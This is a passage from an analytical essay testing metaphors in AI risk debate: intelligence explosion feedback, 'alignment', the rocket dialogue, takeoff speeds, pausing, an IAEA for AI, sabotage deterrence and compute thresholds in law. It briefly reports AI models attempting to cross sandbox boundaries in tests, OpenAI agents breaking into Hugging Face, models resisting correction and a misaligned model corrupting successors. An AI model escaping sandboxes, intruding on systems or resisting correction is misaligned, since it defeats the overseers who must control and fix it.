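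Von Foerster probably did not expect a doomsday. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues from the discussion section of von Foerster's paper that he expected social, biological or ecological limits to act as a "people-stat", by analogy with a thermostat. On this reading, positive feedback had dominated the past, and negative feedback would take over before the curve reached infinity.

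The feedback loop in AI research may not break in the same way. For humans, the link from technology to population broke, but a company with more efficient software can run more copies of an AI researcher the same day. Other links could break instead, such as the one from more researchers to more discoveries when chips are scarce. As with population, data from before the change might give no sign of it.

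The mathematics has a similar limit. Li and colleagues calculate that, with Chan and colleagues' values and a first doubling of 4.5 months, the equation reaches infinity after 19 months. The tenfold speed-up comes at 17 months, so the forecast relies on the equation until about 90 per cent of the way to the point where it must be false. Von Foerster's curve went wrong about thirty years before the date when it would have reached infinity. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the equation breaks down in the limit, and make their forecast conditional on r staying high and no other bottleneck appearing.

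Ord defends such models by arguing that they only need to fit over a limited range. Exponential growth also runs into limits eventually, yet biologists use it successfully to model the early stages of an outbreak. If a hyperbola described AI progress better than an exponential over a large increase in capability, it would be a successful model even if it failed later. This is a good defence of using the equation, but it makes the range over which the equation holds the main thing to find out. Past data can't establish that range, so anyone extrapolating should state how far they rely on the equation and what would show that it has stopped working.

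### What "explosion" adds

The best defence of the word "explosion" is that it has a defined meaning in the technical literature. Tadepalli uses it for a growth rate that keeps rising while chips and human labour stay fixed. Someone could test this after full automation by timing successive doublings of efficiency. If each doubling took longer than the last with the same chips, r would be below 1 and the prediction would be wrong. With r included, the feedback claim therefore has a quantity, a law and an observation that would refute it, but it lacks a reliable value for r and a known range.

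The defence is weaker than it seems because writers define the word differently. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues define it as capabilities becoming infinite in finite time, and call a weaker condition "self-sustaining acceleration". Ord proves that infinite growth in finite time is impossible if each trip around the loop takes at least some minimum time, however much it adds. Li and colleagues find the same for a fixed delay in their models. Training and testing a new model will probably always take some time, so an intelligence explosion in Cunningham and colleagues' sense may never happen, but one in Chan and colleagues' sense remains quite possible.

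A reader who sees the word without a definition is likely to assume that the change is also sudden, unlimited and uncontrollable. None of these follows from r being above 1.

Burtsev shows that amplification is close to zero when the loop crosses the threshold and rises smoothly from there, so it would be hard to distinguish from ordinary progress. Forethought likewise says that its argument relies on ordinary improvements feeding back into research and, unlike some of the arguments from phase transitions, needs no discontinuous jump. Later doublings can still be very fast. With an r of 1.2, the tenth takes less than two months.

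An observer might also recognise the acceleration late. Li and colleagues derive how many improvements someone must see to tell a rising pace from a constant one. Suppose each improvement raises software efficiency by 10 per cent and the observer accepts a 5 per cent risk of error in each direction. With Chan and colleagues' value for r, the formula gives about 29. Software would by then be nearly 16 times as efficient, and about 11 of the 17 months until the model's average explosion date would have passed. This assumes the observer sees every improvement as it happens. Regulators see far less, so even a gradual acceleration could surprise them.

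Real explosions have limits. Dynamite runs out of fuel, and a nuclear bomb blows itself apart within about a millionth of a second, which brings k below 1. Ord lists limits that AI might meet, including the best performance possible with silicon chips or neural networks, and a lack of training data in some subjects. Chan and colleagues also accept that r must eventually fall below 1, but don't know how much progress could come first. If efficiency could double only three more times, those doublings would take 16 months with an r of 1.2 and 18 months with an r of 1, a difference hardly anyone would notice.

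Ord also suggests that the growth rate might level off before progress does. AI could shorten each pass through the loop until some step could not be sped up any further. Progress would then be exponential, though much faster than today's, until it approached a ceiling. Ord recommends that leading AI companies report how long their loops take, which would help outsiders see which stage the companies had reached.

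Lack of control is the least justified of the three additions, since people run chain reactions safely in hundreds of reactors. AI companies decide how many chips to assign to automated research and when a new model may take part in it. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments prepare to limit how much capabilities can increase in a given period, or to pause particular research workloads. A compulsory review before each new model joins the research would work somewhat like Fermi's late neutrons, by making each cycle of the feedback loop long enough for people to intervene.

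There are good reasons to fear a loss of control during rapid AI progress, but that risk has to be argued for separately. Chan and colleagues warn that people who no longer take part in the research could lose the expertise to find problems in it, and that a misaligned model could corrupt its successors. Both dangers would also exist if r were 0.8, although people would have more time to respond.

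Control by a single company may also be inadequate, because companies learn from one another. Burtsev extends the reproduction number to a group of developers. Suppose there are two similar companies, and each advance at one leads on average to 0.7 further advances there and 0.4 at its rival. Each company's own loop is below the threshold of 1, but across both companies each advance leads to 1.1 more. If each company reviewed only its own figures, it would conclude that it was safely subcritical. If one of them stopped using AI for research, the other's number would fall back to 0.7.

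## Alignment, steering and takeoff

The returns to research describe how fast AI might improve but not what the improved systems would do. Writers on AI often describe that in the language of travel. Developers try to align a system with a goal and steer it there, progress takes off, and people who want to stop it look for the brakes. We can measure a moving object's speed and direction, but only some of these borrowed words have a corresponding measurement in AI.

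### What "alignment" leaves out

A mechanic aligns a car's wheels by measuring a few angles and adjusting them to match the manufacturer's figures. Those figures are fixed, and a second mechanic can check the result against them.

Goals can have directions too, in a mathematical sense. In Karwowski and colleagues' artificial worlds, each reward was a direction, and the angle between the proxy and the true reward helped to determine whether more training did harm. But a single angle doesn't show where two goals differ. Suppose two sets of values have 100 equally weighted parts, agree on 99 and are exactly opposed on the last. The cosine of the angle between them is (99 − 1) ÷ 100, or 0.98, so the angle is only about 11 degrees, even if the part they disagree on is whether to keep people alive.

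The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano uses "alignment" more narrowly. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he said that an AI has intent alignment if it is "trying to do what you want it to do". An AI can meet this definition even if the user's wishes are bad or the attempt fails.

| What an agent does | Is it trying to do what its user wants? | Is the result good? |
|---|---|---|
| Books the train its user asked for | Yes | Yes |
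| Books the wrong train because it misread the timetable | Yes | No |
| Empties a stranger's bank account, as its user asked | Yes | No |
| Refuses to empty the account | No | Yes |

A single scale from "misaligned" to "aligned" cannot represent the last two rows. The game Dungeons & Dragons has a better system, described in Language Log's *Alignment*. It places each character on two axes, law against chaos and good against evil, so a tyrant can be both lawful and evil. Picturing alignment as matching a line also obscures whose wishes the line represents. Højmark and colleagues had to distinguish what the grader, the users, OpenAI's leadership and the law each wanted or required, because a model can satisfy one while violating another.

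Critics often complain that the term "alignment" covers too much. The alignment track of AAAI-26, a large AI conference, invited papers on topics including resistance to attackers, governance and public participation as well as human preferences, according to a call for papers reprinted on the blog Language Log. A company could truthfully report progress on "alignment" after making its model harder to jailbreak, and a reader might conclude that the model had better values. One of the blog's readers objects that the people who deploy AI systems need aligning more than the systems do. Some writers have proposed separate words, "aimability" for getting a system to do what its developers intend and "goalcraft" for choosing good goals, but neither has caught on.

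"Alignment" has probably remained in use because the older term was worse. A Language Log reader recalls that Yudkowsky used to write about "friendly AI", which confused people because he did not mean friendliness in the ordinary sense. "Alignment" sounds more neutral and technical. Its vagueness is also useful, since people who disagree about what is good can still work together on getting systems to follow instructions. Writers can limit the confusion this vagueness causes by saying who is supposed to be aligned with whom, and whether they mean what a system tries to do or what it achieves.

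### Aiming at the Moon

Yudkowsky's dialogue "The Rocket Alignment Problem" (2018) takes place in a world that has aeroplanes but neither calculus nor Newton's law of gravity. Alfonso, a sceptic, thinks a pilot could point a craft at the Moon and adjust on the way. Beth works at an institute for rocket mathematics, a stand-in for Yudkowsky's own Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Beth's argument has three premises:

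1. A rocket pointed at the Moon will miss it.
2. Nobody can plan a better course without a theory of how things move in space.
3. A rocket on a badly wrong course cannot turn round in flight.

A rocket would miss the Moon if its pilot simply pointed it there. The Moon moves about 13 degrees along its orbit each day, so after a three-day flight it would be about 40 degrees from where the pilot had aimed, and gravity would also have bent the rocket's path. Similarly, training an AI system towards a score doesn't reliably produce what its developers wanted. Gao and colleagues' falling gold scores are evidence for this, so the premise carries over to AI.

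To show why theory must come first, Beth describes the simpler problem of how to fire a cannonball so that it circles an airless Earth forever. Newton's physics makes this easy. The ball falls 4.9 metres in its first second, and the Earth's surface curves away by 4.9 metres over a distance of 7.9 kilometres, so a ball fired horizontally at 7.9 kilometres a second never gets closer to the ground. Beth is alarmed that nobody in her world can solve this problem because, although nobody plans to reach the Moon by cannon, anyone able to plan a landing there would find it easy.

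Soares made the same comparison earlier in *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* (2015), which names one of MIRI's counterparts to the cannonball. Existing theories of rational agents assume that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows, which no real system does. A theory without that assumption would help researchers reason about real designs, much as calculus lets engineers discuss curved paths.

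The case for needing a theory is weaker in AI than in spaceflight. Developers have changed their models' behaviour a great deal by trial and error. Anthropic, for example, had no general theory of agents when it produced a successor to Claude Mythos 5 that no longer tried to cross sandbox boundaries in tests. Beth could answer that success with aeroplanes doesn't show how to reach the Moon, and that today's methods may fail on far more capable systems. That is possible, but we don't yet know whether AI goals have a compact theory, as orbits do, so this part of the comparison belongs to the neutral analogy. Soares admits that it is hard to know in advance which research will turn out like the study of gravity and which like the study of the ether.

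Rockets and AI differ most in mid-course correction. Beth fears that steering fins will stop working at high altitude. She is right, because fins need air, but real spacecraft use thrusters. After an engine burn that added about 3 kilometres a second to its speed, Apollo 11 made one course correction on its way to the Moon, changing its speed by about 6 metres a second. This small correction was enough because the course was already nearly right, and Beth allows for such corrections.

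AI developers can make much larger corrections. They can retrain a model after release, restrict its access, withdraw it or go back to an earlier version. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, points out that when people find a new way to jailbreak a model, its developer can fix the flaw in the next version. Rocket companies also get more than one attempt. After a SpaceX rocket blew up on its way to orbit, Zvi (2023) noted in *The Rocket Alignment Problem, Part 2* that the company would have to repair the launch pad and try again.

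Some failures would not allow a second attempt, and Yudkowsky argues elsewhere that the first serious failure of a very powerful AI would be one of them. According to CeSIA, this could happen if AI improves fast enough for a system to become too powerful to modify safely before its developers have a fix ready. To correct a model, developers must notice the fault, control every copy of the model, and be able to change it even if it resists. They may already struggle to notice faults, as OpenAI did when its agents broke into Hugging Face. If a thief copied the weights, they would no longer control every copy. Developers can therefore correct a model that flatters its users too much, but not one running on computers they can't find.

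This is a serious argument, but it doesn't depend on the rocket comparison. The comparison also doesn't provide a way to measure misalignment, because a rocket's miss can be measured in kilometres and nobody has a unit for how far an AI system's goals are from the intended ones. Soares's benchmark is instead whether researchers with an incredibly powerful computer, an automated factory and plenty of money could program the computer to reliably make as much diamond as possible. This separates aiming a system from choosing a worthwhile target, which Soares treats as a different field, but nobody could safely run the test on a system that powerful.

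Defenders of the dialogue reply that Yudkowsky only wanted to explain what kind of research MIRI does. The dialogue does that well, and the comparison is a reasonable prompt for theoretical research. But it assumes, without showing, that AI systems can't be corrected after launch.

### What counts as a takeoff

In AI, "takeoff" refers to how long a change takes. This is closer to the economist Walt Rostow's usage than to the aviation one. Rostow borrowed "take-off" in 1960 for the period in which a poor country shifts to sustained growth. Before each flight, airline pilots calculate a decision speed, above which too little runway remains to stop. Nobody has found an equivalent for AI, so the word itself is no reason to expect a moment after which stopping is impossible.

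In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defined takeoff as the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. These durations are clear, but the endpoints are not, and Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, calls both endpoints "very slippery". In *Superintelligence 6*, an online discussion of the book, one reader found the case for a fast takeoff too qualitative to distinguish AI from other technologies, and another objected that nobody can model an intelligence explosion without a way to measure intelligence.

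In 2018 Christiano proposed an economic definition, under which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This is much easier to check because statisticians already measure output. But *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could develop gradually and still fail the test, because it might have little effect on the economy until late. Suppose AI produces 1 per cent of world output and quadruples its production every year, while everything else stays constant. World output would grow by only 63 per cent over the first three years, then more than double in the fourth.

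| Year | Output from AI | Other output | Total | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 100 | |
| 1 | 4 | 99 | 103 | 3% |
| 2 | 16 | 99 | 115 | 12% |
| 3 | 64 | 99 | 163 | 42% |
| 4 | 256 | 99 | 355 | 118% |

Output more than doubles in the final year but grows by only about 64 per cent over the four years before that. This takeoff is fast by Christiano's definition, although AI's own growth rate never changes.

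Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures capability more directly. Takeoff begins when AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could automate all of them. Davidson guesses that this requires 10,000 times as much effective compute (computation adjusted for software quality). If effective compute for the largest training run grows about threefold a year, that increase takes about eight years. When Davidson includes AI's help with research and allows for uncertainty, the median estimate falls to about three years, with an 80 per cent range from 0.8 to 12.5.

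Davidson then expects superintelligence within another year. That final step is a moderate takeoff in Bostrom's terms, yet people had been calling forecasts like Davidson's "slow". Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* agrees with Davidson that the name is wrong, and compares such progress to skiing down Mount Everest, which is continuous but still terrifying. Christiano was the best-known defender of slow takeoff. He now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). Anyone who took "slow" to mean "safe" would have badly misunderstood his earlier position.

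### Arguing about dates and quantities

People could use measurable definitions to find out where they disagreed. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put the probability that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 below 8 per cent, while Yudkowsky put it above 16 per cent. If we take the figures as exactly 8 and 16, a gold medal would double Yudkowsky's credibility relative to Christiano's, because Yudkowsky had thought it twice as likely. If no AI won gold, Christiano's relative credibility would rise by only about 10 per cent, since 92 ÷ 84 is roughly 1.1.

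In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI each scored 35 points out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the minimum for gold. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) notes that prediction markets had thought this unlikely. The outcome favoured Yudkowsky but provided little evidence about takeoff, the main question. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems the systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already do. Christiano and Yudkowsky had also looked for events that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, but found no clean disagreement that would be settled "before the end of days".

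Explicit models have probably helped more, because they show which quantity a disagreement depends on. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaces "human-level" with milestones such as the Automated Coder, which can do all of an AI company's coding. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the test for this milestone is whether the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Critics can then change one input and see how the forecast changes. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that a single parameter, for how quickly longer tasks get easier to master, could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

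ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, changed a different input, the rate at which AI gets better at judging whether a gain on a test will be useful in practice. With slow improvement, AI matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks in February 2029, and with fast improvement in June 2027. The two sides could study that rate now, without waiting to see who is right about takeoff.

Forecasts with dates can also be checked against what happened, which isn't possible for a forecast that takeoff will be "fast". In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected too little, except the leaders of AI companies, who had mostly expected slightly too much.

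### Momentum and brakes

Momentum is mass times velocity, and it stays constant unless a force acts. A 400-tonne train moving at 50 metres a second keeps rolling when its driver cuts the power. With a braking force of 200,000 newtons, it needs 100 seconds and 2.5 kilometres to stop. Someone who says that AI has too much momentum to stop implies that AI would also keep going after people stopped pushing it.

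AI progress needs constant effort. In Davidson's framework, the growth rate of effective compute in the largest training run is the sum of the growth rates of software quality, computation per dollar and spending, which all depend on people continuing to work and pay. Leaving aside AI's contribution to research, Davidson expects effective compute to grow about fivefold a year at first. Even if nobody deliberately slows it, this falls to about 2.5-fold once developers can no longer devote a larger share of the world's AI chips to one run. The AI Futures Project likewise expects that limits on chips, investment or energy could slow progress, and in some of its simulations an intelligence explosion stalls until developers add more computing power.

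Automated research would weaken this objection without removing it. If AI systems did all the research, progress could continue without human researchers, but it would still use chips and electricity that someone had to supply.

A halt would leave existing models, chips and published ideas in place, which can look like momentum when work resumes. Davidson estimates that software efficiency doubles roughly once a year. If governments banned large training runs for a year but left other research alone, the first run afterwards might use the same chips twice as efficiently. A ban that also covered the research would leave fewer improvements waiting to be used.

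"Brakes" also misleads by suggesting a single driver with a pedal. A pause needs many companies and governments to stop, and each may want to know that the others have stopped too. *The Alignment Problem*, a summary of Yudkowsky's views by a more optimistic writer, gives this lack of coordination as the reason humanity can't simply choose not to build dangerous AI. The claim that a pause is hard is therefore better stated as a claim about verification and incentives, such as those in the race between developers. Inspections, penalties or a different division of the benefits can change both, but the train metaphor leaves out these options.

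A pause is also hard because agreement takes time. Suppose governments began to negotiate when AI could automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, and needed two years to agree. In a fifth to a half of Davidson's simulations, AI could automate all cognitive tasks before they finished. According to the AI Futures Project, computing power and software have since improved faster than Davidson expected, so negotiators who wait for the 20 per cent milestone may have even less time.

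## Nuclear comparisons and numerical thresholds in policy

Governments that agreed to pause AI development would need a way to check on one another, and the most commonly cited precedent is the control of nuclear weapons. It has inspired a theory of deterrence and proposals for an international agency, and nuclear comparisons also appear in debates about new laws. A bad comparison can do more damage in a law than in an essay because officials and courts may have to apply it for decades.

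### How a comparison enters policy

*AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, by the legal researcher Matthijs Maas, describes five stages at which a metaphor can affect how a society responds to a technology. The earliest is invention. Some scholars think the phrase "computer on wheels" helped keep engineers and investors interested in electric cars in the early 2000s, after General Motors cancelled its own. A metaphor then influences which disciplines study the technology's effects, and later whether politicians take an interest. Campaigns that emphasized gruesome injuries helped win bans on blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines, but the same approach has worked less well against "killer robots".

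The fourth stage is choosing a remedy. Officials who think of AI as a product will tend to use product-safety law, which doesn't cover risks that arise during development. Finally, judges often decide new cases by comparing them with old ones. People suing the makers of image generators have called the models "collage tools" that store compressed copies of pictures. Others compare the models to an inspector who measures every picture, which would make training look much less like copying.

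In internet policy, for example, the US military described the internet for more than a decade as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land, sea, air and space. According to Maas, this expanded the military's role in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. The word made a military command look like the natural response, but the military also had real attacks to worry about, so it is hard to know how much of this change the word caused.

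Maas also collected 55 analogies for AI and sorted them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for or what it does to society. The analogies include a brain, a stochastic parrot, a slave, a nuclear weapon, the new electricity and a pollutant. Some have conflicting implications. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* points out that "black box" suggests nobody can understand how AI works, while "organism" suggests scientists can study it.

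Maas holds that a metaphor cannot, in a sense, be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That seems too lenient once a policy depends on the metaphor. A proposal to control AI the way governments control uranium relies on facts about uranium that may not hold for AI. Maas also says that the names of institutions bring in what he calls "reflected analogies". An agency modelled on a nuclear watchdog implies that AI resembles nuclear material, while one modelled on CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, implies that it resembles a shared research project.

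### An agency like the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at a 2026 summit that the world "may need something like an IAEA" for AI (Outlook India, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). He named it as a model again in July, alongside aviation safety rules and international financial standards (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Chesterman and Hall responded in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026) by calling for a global agency, because they think AI is too important to leave to a handful of companies or powerful states.

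IAEA inspectors mostly do accounting. They treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched uranium, as a "significant quantity", an amount for which they can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. They aim to detect the loss of that much within about a month. *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, by the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, describes an equivalent agency for AI that would know where the biggest data centres are, much as the IAEA tracks enriched uranium, and could inspect them.

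| What the IAEA relies on | Counterpart in AI | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Few plants can enrich uranium | Few factories can make advanced chips | Yes, so far |
| Inspectors can detect traces of nuclear material | Large data centres are visible and use a lot of power | For the building, but not for what its chips are computing |
| The amount needed for a bomb hardly changes | The computation needed for a given ability keeps falling | No |
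| Stolen material is missing from the store | A thief can copy model weights and leave the original | No |

Supporters have a good case on the first two rows. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes all the lithography machines used for the most advanced chips, which is a narrower bottleneck than any in the uranium trade. A data centre that uses as much power as a city is also hard to hide. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) combine legal bans on dangerous research with several kinds of verification. They believe their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. Altman makes the political argument that rivals can cooperate on a dangerous technology, since the IAEA did its work while the United States and the Soviet Union were building up their arsenals.

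Critics can draw on the same history. The IAEA doesn't inspect the weapons programmes of the five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers. Two of them, the United States and China, lead in AI, so an agency with the same exemption could miss much of the work it was meant to monitor. The nuclear system was also slow to build. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in 1953, and the treaty that obliges other states to accept full inspections took effect in 1970. Altman told the same summit that early versions of superintelligence could be only a couple of years away.

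Knowing where nuclear material is may not be enough to prevent a crisis. In spring 2025, the IAEA reported that Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. In June, Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Brundage concludes that an IAEA for AI would not be enough to prevent international crises. A supporter can accept that and still want the agency, because without IAEA inspectors, governments would have had to act on worse information about Iran.

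The comparison is most useful for designing an agency, because it directs attention to the supply of chips and to what inspectors would need to see. It doesn't show that inspections would work. Scher and colleagues warn that new methods of developing AI could weaken their proposed agreement, whereas the physics that makes uranium hard to turn into a bomb doesn't change.

### Deterrence by sabotage

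*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, draws on nuclear deterrence. During the Cold War, each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack, so neither had reason to attack first. The paper describes a similar standoff called mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state tried to gain superintelligence alone, its rivals would fear that it might dominate them or lose control of the system, so they would sabotage the project, at first with covert cyberattacks and as a last resort by bombing data centres. Expecting this, no state would try. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper* calls the strategy "a call to action", so the comparison has to be sound enough to act on.

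A threat to ruin a rival's AI training run is in one respect more believable than a nuclear threat. Carrying it out need not kill anyone, while a government that destroys an enemy's cities invites the destruction of its own. Data centres are also large, fixed and dependent on outside power. Leaders do seem to believe that AI offers a decisive advantage. President Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins," according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

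| What nuclear deterrence relied on | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|
| Instruments that detect test explosions and missile launches | Spies or inspectors who can tell how close a project is |
| Weapons that survive an attack, such as missiles on submarines | The ability to sabotage a project before it succeeds |
| Damage that nobody can undo | Delay, because saved copies of the model may survive |

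In the second row, concealment has opposite effects in the two cases. Hidden submarines made the Cold War more stable because neither side could hope to disarm the other, but a hidden data centre makes a standoff based on sabotage less stable because the rival can't find the target. A state that expects sabotage has a reason to hide its project, and its rival then has a reason to strike early.

Spies would also have to recognise the right moment to act. OpenAI had full access to Astra, yet after finding that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, it took more than three weeks to conclude that the model had it. If a rival has a 10 per cent chance each month of discovering and stopping a secret project, its chance of doing so within a year is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72 per cent. If automated research shortens the project to three months, the chance falls to 27 per cent. Deterrence could therefore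 fail when automated research speeds up AI development, which is also when superintelligence is most alarming.

Fear of sabotage may well make some governments more cautious, and these objections don't show that sabotage would fail. But nobody has measured the chance of detecting a project in time, and we can't infer it from the Cold War. Hendrycks and colleagues give a plausible account of the incentives, but the stability of the standoff they describe is still an assumption.

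### What 10²⁵ operations measures

Regulators and lawmakers usually define which AI projects their rules cover by setting a threshold number of arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft.

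Computation adds up over time, so fewer chips can reach 10²⁵ operations by running longer. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, roughly what one of Nvidia's H100 chips achieves in practice, 10,000 chips reach that total in 29 days and 1,000 chips reach it in about 290. Nothing particular happens to the model at that point. A reader who has just heard AI compared to uranium could nevertheless take 10²⁵ for a critical mass, below which nothing dangerous can happen. A sphere of weapons-grade uranium weighing about 50 kilograms can sustain a chain reaction unaided, while a much smaller one can't, however long one waits.

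Under the AI Act, the compute threshold is an administrative filter. A developer can argue that its model lacks the presumed capabilities, and the Commission can add models below the threshold or change the threshold itself. A critical mass depends on physical conditions, so it can't be contested or changed by a regulator's decision. The Act's threshold is more like a tax office's rule of auditing every company above a certain turnover, which doesn't assume that fraud begins at that turnover.

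A training compute threshold has advantages as a filter. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text, so a developer can calculate the total before training starts. Tests of dangerous abilities can't be run until there is a model to test, and the model may recognise that it is being tested. A filter also needs only a rough link between computation and danger, because the models it flags are then examined more closely.

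An American bill would use the same figure to decide who must stop work. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would halt work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The figure may be too crude for that purpose, even if it is good enough to decide who must submit a risk assessment.

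Other proposals are more plainly administrative. A 2025 U.S. Senate bill would fine developers at least $1 million a day if they avoided a federal testing programme. It covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes as deliberately high. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, combines a computation threshold with a requirement that the model bring in at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. The revenue threshold is clearly a policy choice rather than a physical limit, but it could leave out a company whose powerful model earns little.

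### How the line drifts

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the amount needed falls threefold a year, it falls by a factor of 3⁴, or 81, in four years. An ability that first took 10²⁵ operations then takes about 1.2 × 10²³, which a hundred of the same chips could perform in 36 days.

Researchers don't agree on the current rate. Forethought cites an eight-month halving time for training language models, which is about 2.8-fold a year and close to this example. Published estimates in Cunningham and colleagues' 2026 list range from 1.5-fold to tenfold.

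| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Needed after two years | Needed after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10²³ | 1.0 × 10²¹ |

The range is wide, but at every rate in it, the computation needed for the ability falls below a fixed threshold within a year. This has already happened with GPT-4, which was released in March 2023 and took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, according to outside researchers' estimates. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which outscored the original GPT-4 on most standard tests with about a sixth of the computation. DeepSeek reports that V3 uses 37 billion weights at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That implies 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, operations, which is below the European threshold.

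The largest training runs keep growing, so a fixed threshold also covers more models that are no longer exceptional. Legislators would have to raise the threshold to keep covering only the most advanced models, but lower it to keep covering a particular dangerous ability. If a law doesn't state which of these is its purpose, officials have no way to decide when the threshold is out of date.

Training computation also reflects only part of what makes a model capable. Bengio and colleagues report large gains on complex problems from letting models use more computation while they answer. The same model can therefore become more capable without any change in the training computation that the law counts.

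For these reasons, the procedure for changing a threshold may matter more than its starting value. The European Commission can amend its threshold through secondary legislation. Under the 2025 Senate bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution. At a threefold change per year, a two-year delay would leave the threshold off by a factor of nine. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that its own thresholds are guesses. It also notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty left the details of inspections to agreements between each country and the IAEA. This is probably the most useful nuclear precedent for a threshold that has to change over time.

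### Borrowed words in the bills of 2026

Sanders compared the possible harm from AI to the Chernobyl disaster, and Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* reports that the penalties in his superintelligence bill would be on a par with those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Comparisons in speeches have no legal effect, but the bill's borrowed term "precursor" would. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion article, the bill names six "precursor" traits, on the ground that each "could lead to" superintelligence, and would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them.

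In chemistry, a precursor is a substance that takes part in the reaction that produces another. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists precursors of poison gases, and chemists know which reaction connects each one to its product. Many have ordinary uses. Manufacturers put thiodiglycol, a precursor of mustard gas, in ballpoint ink. The treaty allows this, but requires plants that handle more than a tonne of thiodiglycol a year to declare it.

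Some of the bill's traits fit this meaning better than others. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, which might lead to superintelligence through the feedback loop in AI research. Roll Call lists others, including the ability to deceive humans and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. These are dangerous in themselves, but neither is obviously a step towards superintelligence. A legislator could reasonably ban them, but would have to defend the ban on the ground that they are dangerous.

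Courts generally apply a statute's definition of a word, whatever the word's origin, and a list of traits is much clearer than the word alone, but the traits still need limits. Reason cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's use in research. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research. The bill's sponsors say in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", and Reason concludes from this that the bill would outlaw existing systems.

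The bill's supporters may accept that result, since a pause is part of their purpose, although Casar says the bill would not pause all AI. Developers still need to know exactly what the bill prohibits, because reckless as well as intentional violations carry up to 20 years in prison. Casar has also proposed a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, a term the current bill uses once and never defines. That ban would need a measure of self-improvement, such as how much faster researchers work with one model than with its predecessor.

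Official reports can also supply terms for later laws. The *International AI Safety Report* makes no policy recommendations, but it notes that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn companies' safety practices into legal requirements. Words such as "frontier" may enter the law this way. Maas warns that courts often give undefined terms their ordinary meaning, which may differ from what specialists intended, and that "frontier" suggests a wild, unregulated space.

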